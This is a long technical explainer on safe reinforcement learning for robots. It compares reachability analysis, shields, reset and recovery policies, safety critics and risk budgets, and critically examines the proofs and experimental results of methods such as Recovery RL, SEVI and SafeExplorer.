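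This switch needs to check only the current state because the theory assumes continuous time. The system can leave the set only by crossing its edge, and the controller can act as soon as the system reaches it. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds needs the extra metre because the system could cross the edge between actions.

The designer has to know the approximate dynamics and set bounds on the disturbances. Wide bounds make the recoverable set small and leave the task policy little freedom, but if the bounds are too narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real robot. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by learning the disturbances during operation with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They set the bounds according to that uncertainty.

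They also prove that the robot can retreat to a smaller set if part of the model is wrong. For any α ≥ 0, the safe controller can keep the system where V ≥ α, and the disturbance bounds have to be correct only in the states where V = α. For example, a car that always stays at least 2 m from a wall is safe even if there is unexpected ice on those last 2 m, because it never drives on them.

In one experiment, a small quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground and never crashed, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. The researchers then turned on a fan, a disturbance the quadrotor had not met before. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, explains that the controller also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in the safety guarantee. The quadrotor therefore moved away from the fan. Without this check, the same disturbance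 could make it hit the ground.

The method is hard to apply to complex robots because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable needs 10,000 points to cover the car's distance and speed, and a trillion to cover a system with six variables. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose examples with few variables, though they point to techniques that split some larger problems into smaller ones.

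### Shields built from rules

*Shielding* enforces rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A rule for the milk robot might be "never open the gripper before the carton is on a surface". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an algorithm builds the shield from such rules and a simplified model of the environment. During learning, the shield overrides actions that could lead to a broken rule. In a finite model, an algorithm can find these actions by deletion, as with the toy car.

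The designer needs to know the rules and the model in advance, but not how the task policy learns. The model can omit details that don't affect safety, such as the carton's colour, though its weight might matter. It must include every relevant way the environment can respond. If the carton can slip and the model omits this, a permitted action may put the robot in a state from which the shield cannot save the carton.

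Goodall and Belardinelli note that designers often make the model pessimistic for this reason, which limits classical shielding to known environments or simple rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* says the main drawback of its method is that it needs an approximate model of unsafe actions. In its experiments, agents with shields did at least as well as those without, and in most cases they learned better. The paper therefore considers the model worth the effort of building.

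### Returning to the start

Designers who have no model can train the robot to undo its actions. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train one policy to perform a task and a reset policy to return the robot to its starting state. Before each step, the reset policy's value function rates the proposed action. If the rating is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy's only reward is 1 for a successful return, the rating can be read as the probability that the return will succeed.

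Rescues end in the starting state, so the robot begins in a state that meets the condition on the start. The other conditions depend on what the robot has learned, and its value function can be badly wrong early in training. Eysenbach and colleagues accept that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and a person has had to reset it.

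The method needs no model of the dynamics, but the designer must supply a reward for getting close to the start and a test for whether the robot has returned. The robot must also be able to return from at least one of the states with the highest task reward. This excludes tasks such as pouring milk into coffee, because the robot cannot separate the two again.

Being able to return to the start also differs from being safe. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grid tests, two goals were equally rewarding, but the agent could not leave one of them. The reset policy steered it away from that goal, which is useful if the agent has to practise again but unnecessary if the goal is harmless. But a robot might scratch the shelf on its way back and still pass the test for a return. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise scratches in the reward or check for them in the test.

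All the experiments were in simulation. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the agent matched the reward of a standard method with half as many manual resets. A two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with the standard method and earned a higher final reward. In a grid test, making the threshold stricter by raising it from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. However, the value function had to be reliable. When a single network estimated it in the puck task, the agent failed to learn and still needed many resets, so most of the experiments used 20 networks.

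### Testing one rescue at a time

The switch can simulate each proposed action and the recovery that would follow, as Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter does, so the designer does not have to calculate the whole recoverable set in advance. An earlier version, model predictive shielding, requires a known environment without random disturbances.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, February 2026) extended the idea to unknown dynamics. The designer supplies a linear backup controller, which corrects the system in proportion to its deviation from a balance point. The designer must also know an *invariant set*, a region around that point that the system never leaves under this controller, and the system has to start inside it. Gaussian processes learn the rest of the dynamics from data.

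Goodall calls a state recoverable if the system can take the task policy's action and then return to the invariant set within N steps of backup control, without a violation along the way. A pole balanced on a cart may therefore lean further than the invariant set allows, as long as the controller can bring it back in time. Predictions of future states are uncertain, so for each future step the shield calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability at least 1 − ε_t. It accepts the task policy's action if every ellipsoid lies within the allowed states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

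The safety proof uses the same induction with probabilities added. If the chance of a failed rescue is at most ε_t at each step, the chance of any failure during an attempt is at most the sum of these values. For a chance of 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps, the bound is 10%. The bound holds only if the Gaussian processes' error estimates are correct and the predicted states are close to normally distributed. On the obstacle-avoidance tasks, the predicted states failed tests of normality at every step from the 12th to the 20th. Goodall nevertheless considers the approximation broadly valid, and in an example from the cart-pole task the ellipsoids contained the sampled states.

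Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. By the end of training, it prevented all violations in every task. Some violations occurred earlier, when the models were not yet accurate. The shield also reduced reward in some tasks. In one task, where a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the average return was 30.7. A shield given the exact dynamics reached 65.1 in an easier version without disturbances. A Lagrangian method reached 171, but its probability of staying safe was only 0.81.

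The checks are slow. For the cart and pole, with 1,000 data points, each one took 0.75 seconds to look 5 steps ahead and 6.5 seconds to look 100 steps ahead. A simulation can be paused during a check, but a car moving at 10 m/s would travel 7.5 m during the shorter one. Estimating the risk from random simulations would be even slower. Verifying a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would require about 46,000 simulated rescues per check, and simulating only 5,000 over 100 steps took almost two minutes.

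The most complex task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the task policy never controlled the robot. The robot committed no violations, and its return of 1,000 was exactly the bonus for staying upright. Goodall attributes this to the limits of the linear controller and the small region in which its safety could be verified, and suggests that complex robots may need learned backup controllers.

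## What can be guaranteed when safety is learned?

A safety proof for a braking car relies on the known deceleration of its brakes, but Recovery RL has only a critic and a recovery policy trained on recorded transitions. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that these protect the agent when the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions reduce the critic's value. They do not prove that training produces such a pair, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. They write that their method would have properties similar to those of the reachability framework that protected the quadrotor if the dynamics and a safe set were known, but Recovery RL is meant for robots whose designers know neither.

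### How the critic and the recovery policy fail

A critic can be wrong because violations are rare in its data. If a gentle pull on a wet carton tips it 1% of the time, and the recordings contain 50 such pulls, there is a 61% chance that none of them tipped the carton. In that case, the critic learns a risk close to 0. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent cannot avoid all failures if it learns purely from practice and gets a signal only when it fails.

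The critic also gives estimates for actions that nobody has tried. If the recordings contain pulls of 1 to 3 newtons, and spill rates rise from 1% to 3% over that range, a network may extend the trend and predict 6% at 6 newtons, even if the carton tips every time the force exceeds 5 newtons. Such an error spreads because the critic's training target for one action includes its estimate for the next action, which may be missing from the data.

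A third source of error is that the critic lags behind changes in the task policy. When the task policy always turns back near the edge of the shelf, approaching the edge is fairly safe, and the critic learns a low value for it. If the task policy then learns to drag cartons along the edge because this saves time, approaching the edge immediately becomes more dangerous, but the critic's value for it rises only over many updates.

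The recovery policy makes these errors worse because it picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. If ten possible recovery actions each have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.15 on average. The policy will appear to halve the risk, although the true risk is still 0.3. Recovery RL reduces this effect by using the higher of two critics' estimates, but this does not help with errors that both critics share.

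Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. They consider this encouraging because the switch could trigger an alert to a human supervisor in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn. But a supervisor can help only if alerted early enough, and a violation during recovery may mean that the switch happened too late.

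*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports the same pattern for a simulated cart that balances a pole. All the mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, and the paper attributes them to late switching. In a typical failed attempt, the critics that estimated the risk disagreed widely before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had trained little on those states and actions. Results also varied greatly between trained safety policies. One led to no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25. A designer therefore has to test the exact safety policy that will run on the robot, since good results from another one trained in the same way are weak evidence of how it will perform.

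### Whose risk should the critic measure?

Goodall and Belardinelli use a critic that estimates risk as if only the recovery policy acts after the proposed action. They object that Recovery RL rejects some actions needlessly because it measures the composite policy's risk.

Early in training this could affect nearly every action. Suppose the composite policy causes a violation with probability 0.01 on each step, and 60 steps remain. Without a discount, even the gentlest pull then has a risk of about 45%, so a switch with a threshold of 0.3 rejects it. If the recovery policy alone would fail in 2% of cases, a switch that uses Goodall and Belardinelli's critic accepts the pull. Rejecting every task action also changes the composite policy, because the recovery policy is then always in control. The risk drops to 2%, and as the critic gradually learns this, the switch starts to admit the task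 policy's actions again, which raises the risk.

Recovery RL's discount hides most of this problem. With γ_risk at 0.8, the same 60 steps add only about 0.04 to the critic's value, so the switch allows the gentle pull. But a steep discount can also make the switch intervene too late.

Measuring the recovery policy's risk can also go wrong if that policy is poor. Suppose it drops nearly empty cartons 40% of the time, while the task policy has learned to handle them and drops only 5%. An accurate critic of the composite policy leaves the task policy in control. A critic of the recovery policy assigns the task policy's actions a risk of around 40%, so the switch rejects them and gives control to the recovery policy.

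But once the recovery policy is fixed, its risk stays the same however the task policy changes, and this makes a proof possible.

### A limit on the whole run

Limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the risk of a whole run. At every step, the switch may estimate that the recovery policy could still take over with a risk of only 0.01, but the task policy can incur that risk again with each action. If each of 100 actions has an immediate risk of 0.01, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

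Goodall and Belardinelli therefore set a separate limit ε_t for each step. Write p(s, a) for the chance of a violation if the robot takes action a in state s and the recovery policy controls it from then on. Their Theorem 1 has two conditions:

- From every starting state, the recovery policy alone would cause a violation with probability below ε.
- At step t, the switch admits the task policy's action only if p(s, a) < ε_t, and the limits ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … add up to at most ε.

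The theorem states that the composite policy then causes a violation with probability at most ε over the whole run.

The proof uses the last step t on which the task policy acted. If the task policy never acted, the recovery policy controlled the robot throughout, and the condition on the start limits the risk to ε. Otherwise, the check at step t ensures that the risk from then on is below ε_t, and the proof bounds the risk before step t by ε₀ + … + ε_{t−1}. These two bounds add up to at most ε.

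As in the proof for known dynamics, the task policy can be anything. The recovery policy only has to be good enough from the starting states, not the safest possible. As it improves, p(s, a) falls and the switch allows more of the task policy's actions.

The proof omits one case. The recovery policy may have to act before the switch admits any task action, and no ε_t covers the risk of those steps. Suppose ε = 0.05 and there are 100 steps with a limit of 0.0005 each. The carton starts on the edge of the shelf, and any first action tips it with probability 0.04. After that, the recovery policy can keep the carton safe. This start meets the first condition, since 0.04 is below 0.05. The switch rejects the task policy's first action, the recovery policy acts, and the carton tips in 4% of attempts. In the remaining attempts, the task policy can take 99 actions with a risk of just under 0.0005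 each. The total risk is then about 8.6%, above the promised 5%.

The argument supports a weaker bound, which is the recovery policy's risk from the starting state plus the sum of the limits. This total can approach 2ε. A designer who wants a total of ε can reserve part of it for the risk from the start and make the limits sum to the rest. If the recovery policy almost never fails from a starting state, the reserved part can be tiny.

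### Spending the risk budget

The simplest way to choose the limits is to divide ε equally among the steps. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, each action may have a risk of up to 0.0005. A shortcut with a risk of 0.04 has 80 times the allowed risk, so the switch blocks it, even though a run that took this shortcut and no other risk would stay within the budget.

For runs with no fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to ε over infinitely many steps. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 on the first step, 0.0003 on the tenth and 0.000003 on the hundredth. The switch would still block the shortcut on the first step, and by the hundredth it would block almost every action that carries any risk.

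They say equal division is typically too conservative and describe a running balance as an alternative. The balance starts at ε, and the switch compares p(s, a) with what is left. If the shortcut's whole risk of 0.04 falls on the next step, the switch allows it because the balance is 0.05. If the carton survives, the new balance is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 0.01. The remainder is divided by 0.96 because only 96% of attempts get this far.

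The rule deducts only the immediate risk, to avoid counting a later danger repeatedly. For example, if every attempt ends with putting the carton down, which goes wrong 3% of the time, then every earlier action has a p(s, a) of at least 0.03. If the switch deducted 0.03 each time, the balance would fall to 0.02 after one step, and the switch would reject every action after that, even though the carton had not yet been put down.

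Theorem 1 does not cover the running balance, because the limits on successive steps can add up to much more than ε. The total risk can also exceed ε. For example, an action might carry no immediate risk but wedge the carton in 10% of cases and otherwise leave it secure. If the recovery policy spills a wedged carton 49% of the time and never spills a secure one, p(s, a) is 0.049. The switch admits the action, and the balance stays at 0.05. The wedged cartons contribute 0.049 to the total risk, but in the other 90% of cases the task policy can still take on a risk of 0.05, which brings the total to about 0.094.

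ProbShield, another method for known dynamics, avoids this by dividing the budget among the possible next states. Here it would have to assign 0.49 to the wedged state and about 0.001 to the secure one. The agent has to choose these shares as well as its actions, and Goodall and Belardinelli note that this makes optimisation harder.

### Three ways to check an action

The theorem assumes that the switch can check p(s, a) reliably. Goodall and Belardinelli describe three versions of their method, each with a different way of checking p(s, a). All three use tables with one entry for each state-action pair, so they suit problems with few states.

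In the *exact* version, the designer knows all the transition probabilities but not the rewards. The algorithm computes the safest recovery policy and its risks before training, so the guarantee applies from the first step, subject to the correction for the start.

The *model-based* version estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If a sharp pull at the edge tipped the carton in 30 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.6. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next H steps. This requires the further assumption that if an action's eventual risk reaches the limit, its risk within H steps does too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will soon hit it.

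The assumption fits slow dangers less well. If the recovery policy has a constant risk of 0.0005 per step, the risk over 20 steps is just under 0.01, so an action would satisfy a limit of 0.01 with H = 20. Over 1,000 steps, the risk is 39%. The action would fail the limit with H = 21, but the designer cannot know in advance how large H must be. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing H until the agent is as safe as required, or choosing it from prior knowledge of the system.

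The *model-free* version does not estimate transition probabilities. It keeps one table for each number of remaining steps and updates them from experience with the rule

Q⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a) = E[max(c, Q⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾(s′, a_rec))].

Here c is 1 if the next state s′ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and a_rec is the recovery policy's action in s′. The entry Q⁽⁰⁾(s, a) therefore converges to the chance of a violation within H steps. Convergence requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In the proof, Goodall and Belardinelli write that the check "may be wrong at first" but eventually stops making mistakes. They do not bound the number of violations before then.

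The rules in all three versions can depend on earlier events. In one test, for example, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Each version adds a component to the state that records how far the rule has progressed, which makes a violation an ordinary state that the agent must not enter. The designer supplies this component, so the model-based version does not have to learn how it works.

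### How much experience a guarantee needs

For the model-based version, Theorem 2 gives the number of visits to each state-action pair that is enough for a reliable check. If the estimated transition probabilities are wrong by at most ε′/H for every pair, the errors add up to at most ε′ over H steps. The switch can allow for this by admitting an action only if its estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε′. Estimating a probability to within a small error e takes on the order of 1/e² observations, and each pair can lead to any of |S| states, where |S| is the number of states. The required number of visits to every pair is therefore on the order of

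(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that the estimates are worse than required. Because δ appears only inside the logarithm, high confidence costs little. Precision is much more expensive. With H = 20 and ε′ = 0.01, the factor (H/ε′)² is 4 million. With 100 states, that makes 400 million visits to each pair, before the logarithm and any constant factor. If there are four actions, the total is 160 billion steps.

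Dividing the risk budget over a run makes this worse, because ε′ has to be smaller than ε_t. If ε_t is 0.0005, (H/ε′)² is more than 1.6 billion.

Those visits include the dangerous pairs. If a sharp pull at the edge of the shelf tips the carton half the time, 400 million visits mean 200 million spills. In a simulator this only takes time, but a physical robot would do the damage long before the guarantee applied. The theorem shows that this many visits are enough but does not show that they are necessary, so the method may work with far fewer. A designer could also count every poorly known action as a violation when calculating risks. The estimates would then lean too high rather than too low, and the robot would not have to repeat a dangerous action millions of times just to measure its risk.

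Tables are impractical for camera images, so Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version with neural networks. It uses DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. For each check, it simulates the proposed action and the recovery policy 512 times and counts the predicted violations. Their formula for the tabular case would require about 106,000 simulations per check for an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, although that formula covers the worst case.

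The neural version also uses a fixed limit of 0.01 on every step. In Seaquest, the submarine game, an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits add up to 270 and Theorem 1 gives no useful bound on the total risk. Dividing a total risk budget of 0.05 equally would leave about 0.000002 per step, but the smallest nonzero risk that 512 simulations can estimate is 1 in 512, or about 0.002. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the limit freely gives up the theorem's guarantee, and they claim safety for this version only if the learned model is accurate enough.

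### Critics that lean towards caution

A critic can also be trained to overestimate risk where it has little data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this in 2020 without a separate recovery policy. During training, their method raises the critic's risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects cancel for actions that are equally common in both, but actions that the policy would often choose and has seldom tried end up with higher risk estimates.

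In the simplest case, with a separate table entry for each action and a fixed training target, the result is

learned risk = target + w · (p_policy/p_data − 1),

where w is the strength of the correction, p_policy is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and p_data is the action's share of the recorded data. If the policy chooses sharp pulls half the time, but they make up only 10% of the data, then w = 0.1 raises their estimated risk by 0.4, for example from 0.3 to 0.7.

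The correction lowers the risk estimates for familiar actions. Gentle pulls make up the other 90% of the data and the other half of the policy's choices, so their estimate drops by about 0.04. If their true risk is 0.05, the critic's estimate is less than 0.01. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimates are still about 0.18 too high, so the critic can overestimate risk on average while underestimating it for gentle pulls.

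Before each step, the method draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none passes the threshold. The threshold depends on how often the agent failed in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, an acceptable failure rate of 0.1 and a recent rate of 0.04, the threshold is 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.04) = 0.0006. If the recent rate is above 0.1, the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

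Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each update of the policy, which holds with high probability:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + γ · √(2κ) · A/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the acceptable failure rate, ζ is the error in measuring the recent rate, and Δ is the average overestimate. κ limits how far one update may change the policy, and A measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk in any state. The bound falls as Δ grows and rises with κ, which explains why cautious estimates and small updates help. With ordinary settings, however, it does not give a usable limit. If γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and A = 0.01, the last term is 14, while a probability cannot exceed 1. Cancelling that term would require an average overestimate of about 0.14. The practical evidence comes from five simulated tasks, in which the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier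 methods.

### Critics that report their own uncertainty

A single risk estimate cannot distinguish an action that tipped the carton in 10 of 100 recorded attempts from an untried action that the network happens to rate at 0.1. The switch in *SEVI* therefore also applies a separate threshold to *epistemic uncertainty*, an estimate of how much the risk value would change with more data.

The critic in *SEVI* works with the logarithm of the odds of a violation, which can take any value, and converts its estimate back into a probability. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers. The first, m, is the estimated log-odds. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how uncertain that estimate is:

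uncertainty = β / (ν · (α − 1)).

The ratio β/(α − 1) is the expected noise in a single training target. The number ν acts like a count of observations, so a larger ν means less uncertainty. For example, m = −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. With β = 2, α = 3 and ν = 1, the uncertainty is 1, and one standard deviation either way covers risks from about 4% to 23%. With ν = 10, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the range is 7% to 13%.

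In the simulated Block Plucking task, a robot has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The thresholds for this task are 0.44 for risk and 0.56 for uncertainty. A switch based only on risk would allow both actions in the example. With the uncertainty threshold added, the recovery policy replaces the action that has little evidence behind it.

The training loss has two parts. The first rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the observed targets. The second multiplies the size of each error by 2ν + α, so the penalty for a wrong estimate grows with the amount of evidence the network assigns to it. Both parts use only recorded transitions, so nothing in the loss forces ν to be low for an action unlike any in the data. The uncertainty estimate for such an action is itself an extrapolation.

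*SEVI* tests whether its critics' uncertainty falls as they get more training data. The researchers trained critics on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded attempts from one region where a robot often failed to insert a USB connector, and evaluated them all on the same 50 other attempts. Uncertainty fell steadily with more data, which supports the method's main assumption for one region of one task.

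Adding the uncertainty threshold also reduced unsafe events during training. In Block Plucking, they fell from 234 with the risk threshold alone to 154 with both thresholds. In a second simulated task, where the robot puts a nut on a peg, they fell from 360 to 310. A conventional critic with the same recovery policy had 220 and 358 unsafe events, so the new type of critic was no safer than the old one when the switch used only the risk threshold.

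Earlier methods measured uncertainty by training several critics and comparing their estimates. *SEVI* needs only one pass through its network, which took 1 millisecond in Block Plucking, compared with 7 milliseconds for a group of critics. Both are fast enough, because the robot in that task chooses an action every 20 milliseconds. The stronger argument for the new critic is that it classified attempts as safe or unsafe more accurately than the alternatives when the researchers changed the appearance or layout of the scene. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on safe attempts and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

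But under the changed conditions, it detected only 73% of unsafe attempts in Block Plucking and 48% in the nut task. The thresholds had been set with 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. Even if a switch had caught all 50 failures, its true miss rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

Uncertainty can also trigger the recovery policy in places where it has never trained. If the robot encounters an unfamiliar object, the critic's high uncertainty may correctly reflect a lack of data, but the recovery policy may not have trained on the object either. In *SEVI*, the recovery policy's reward does not include uncertainty, and the switch does not check the recovery policy's actions. *SEVI* claims no formal guarantee against violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited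 data.

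## Does the split beat a single constrained policy in experiments?

Neural-network critics and recovery policies have no usable guarantee, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments. In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported that separate task and recovery policies had a large advantage over single-policy methods. Newer simulations of walking robots also show far fewer accidents while the robot learns its task. But much of that advantage disappears once the count includes accidents from the recovery policy's own training, and a poor recovery policy can be worse than none.

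### The original comparison

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. In Navigation 1 and Navigation 2, a point starts about 50 units from its goal and must get within 1 unit of it without hitting an obstacle or the edge of the workspace, while random noise disturbs its movements. Maze is the task with the walls, and Object Extraction is the one with the red block. Image Maze is a shorter maze in which the agent sees only camera images and isn't given its coordinates. The sixth task adds a second arm to Object Extraction. This arm moves back and forth through the workspace, and touching it is also a violation.

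The Recovery RL paper compares its method with an unconstrained agent and five single-policy methods. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation. Lagrangian relaxation adds the critic's risk estimate to the policy's training objective, weighted by a multiplier that adjusts automatically. Risk-sensitive policy optimization uses the same objective but lowers the multiplier to zero on a fixed schedule, so the agent starts cautiously and increasingly pursues reward. Reward constrained policy optimization subtracts the risk estimate, scaled by an adjustable multiplier, from the reward at every step. SQRL combines Lagrangian relaxation with a filter for risky actions.

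Every method learned the task with soft actor-critic. All except the unconstrained agent and the fixed-penalty method also had a safety critic pretrained on the same offline data, so these methods differ mainly in how they use the critic. SQRL is the most informative comparison because it filters actions without a second policy.

The researchers scored each method by the ratio

(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1),

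where adding 1 avoids division by zero. An agent with 300 successes and 9 violations scores 30.1. They ran each method ten times per task with different random seeds and averaged the results. Recovery RL beat the next-best method on every task, and they put its advantage at 2 to 20 times.

Most of the gap came from violations. The single-policy methods often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but had many more violations. In the task with the moving arm, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best competitor, and its ratio was higher only because it had fewer violations.

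In both Object Extraction tasks, only the model-based version of Recovery RL clearly beat the single-policy methods. The model-free version, whose recovery network outputs an action directly, did much worse. The benefit of a second policy in these tasks therefore depended heavily on how that policy chose its actions.

### How fair was the comparison?

The ratio fixes the trade-off between successes and violations, regardless of how serious a violation is. An agent with 100 successes and 1 violation scores 50.5, while one with 400 successes and 9 violations scores 40.1. If a violation means a broken robot, the first agent may be better, but if it means someone has to pick up a fallen block, most owners would prefer the second.

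Averaging ratios over runs also gives a lot of weight to lucky runs. Suppose all ten runs have 500 successes, nine of them have 9 violations, and one has none. The nine runs score 50 each and the tenth scores 501, so the average is 95, almost twice the score of a typical run. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plotted successes and violations separately, so readers can see how each affects the ratio.

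The tuning order may have favoured Recovery RL. The Recovery RL paper first tuned the risk discount γ_risk and the threshold ε for its own method, then used the same values for the single-policy methods with a critic. This gave all these methods a critic trained in the same way. But switching to a recovery policy can work well even if the critic's risk estimate rises only shortly before an accident, while a single policy that learns from those estimates may need them to rise earlier.

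In Object Extraction, the model-based version used γ_risk = 0.85 and ε = 0.35, while its competitors used the model-free version's settings of 0.75 and 0.25. With the first pair, an accurate critic's risk estimate crosses the threshold six steps before a violation that is certain to occur, compared with four steps for the second pair. Some of the model-based version's lead in this task may therefore come from its settings.

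The researchers tuned the competitors' penalties extensively and reported the best results. The chosen starting values ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the tasks, which supports the argument that penalties are hard to set in advance. Searching for the right penalty on a physical robot would cause further violations, which the ratio doesn't count. It also doesn't count violations that would occur while searching for γ_risk and ε.

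The ratio also leaves out the deliberate violations in the offline data. A violating state appears in 455 of the 8,000 recorded transitions in Navigation 1, 778 of 8,000 in Navigation 2, 896 of 20,000 in the task with the moving arm, and 3,466 of 20,000 in Image Maze.

Suppose two methods each have 400 successes in Navigation 1, the first with 1 violation and the second with 19. Their ratios are about 200 and 20, so the first looks ten times better. If the 455 recorded violations count too, the ratios are 0.88 and 0.84, and the first leads by only about 4%. The order stays the same because both methods used the same recordings. Whether to count the recorded violations depends on how much damage collecting them does. A slow, supervised bump may do little, and reusing recordings left over from another task does no further damage.

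The fixed penalty used no recorded violations. In Navigation 1, it could therefore have 455 more violations than Recovery RL during practice without having a higher total. This comparison also cannot separate the benefit of a second policy from that of the data. Thananjeyan and colleagues included the fixed penalty because it was simple and worked surprisingly well.

Their reward plots have the opposite bias. They omit attempts with violations, so a method that often crashes can still look good if its remaining attempts go well. Recovery RL nevertheless reached better solutions faster in every task except the one with the moving arm.

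In ablation tests, Recovery RL depended heavily on learning about constraint violations before online training. Its performance on Object Extraction fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 offline transitions. But the offline data alone cannot explain its lead over the other methods with a critic, because they had that data too.

### Which policy was in control during a violation?

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was active when each violation occurred. The table shows the percentage of violations that occurred while it was active. Navigation 1 and Navigation 2 had too few violations for a useful breakdown.

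| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |

In Object Extraction, the critic detected danger before almost every violation, but the recovery policy did not prevent the violations. The recovery policy may have chosen bad actions, or the critic may have detected the danger too late, which the researchers also count as a recovery error.

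Suppose the gripper pushes a block so hard that nothing can stop it from toppling, and the critic's estimate crosses the threshold one step later. The recovery policy takes over, the block falls, and the violation is counted as occurring during recovery. It would be counted the same way if the recovery policy had ten steps in which it could have steadied the block but failed to. In a simulator, a designer can tell these cases apart by starting the recovery policy from a state several steps before the switch. If the block now stays upright, the switch was too late. If it still falls, the recovery policy may need more training, or the block may already have been impossible to save.

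With the moving arm, 73% of the model-based version's violations happened while the task policy was in control, after the critic had rated the actions below the threshold. The critic may have underestimated the risk, since its 896 recorded violations had to cover both toppled blocks and collisions with the arm. But even an accurate critic would not prevent every violation, because with this version's settings of γ_risk = 0.85 and ε = 0.25, the switch allows an action with a 29% chance of a violation on the next step. More data would help correct any underestimate, but blocking such actions requires a lower threshold.

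The percentages do not show which version of Recovery RL was safer. If one version has 100 violations, 27 of them during recovery, the other 73 happened while the task policy was in control. A second version with the same 73 but 89 during recovery has 162 violations, 55% of them during recovery. The second percentage is higher only because the recovery policy failed 62 more times.

### Learning to walk with fewer falls

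*SafeExplorer* compared single-policy methods with several ways of learning from a recovery policy's steps. The experiments used the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1, with ten training runs per method. Each run lasted 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. A violation was a fall that ended the attempt.

The two single-policy methods were CPO, which also appeared in the Safety Gymnasium tests, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an automatically adjusted penalty to PPO. Both had a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. The methods with recovery all used the same posture-based switch and the same fixed recovery policy, which had been trained separately to keep the robot upright.

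The table gives the average number of falls per training run, along with the final reward on Ant.

| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Relabelling with a penalty for recovery steps | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
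| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

PPO had 255 times as many falls as the new method on HalfCheetah, 43 times as many on Ant and 21 times as many on Go1. The first two figures are uncertain because a few bad runs can change the average considerably. In a separate set of ten runs with the same settings, the new method averaged 33 falls on HalfCheetah and 423 on Ant. With PPO's numbers unchanged, the ratios would be 118 and 89.

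The single-policy methods did well on HalfCheetah, the easiest robot. Both stayed within their limit and had about as few falls as *SafeExplorer*'s method, but their final rewards were around 2,750, compared with its 3,855. A single policy was the better choice for reaching a modest reward of 2,400. PPO-Lagrangian reached it in all ten runs after about one fall, while the method with recovery reached it in nine runs after about eight.

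On Go1, the two constrained methods failed to meet their limit on falls. CPO ended with 0.96 falls per attempt, 19 times the limit, so nearly every attempt ended in a fall. It fell more than twice as often as unconstrained PPO and earned about a tenth of the reward. *SafeExplorer* attributes the failure to the methods penalising a fall only after it has happened, and rules out poor tuning. But both methods ran with mostly default settings from a software library, so the results are weaker evidence of what careful tuning could achieve.

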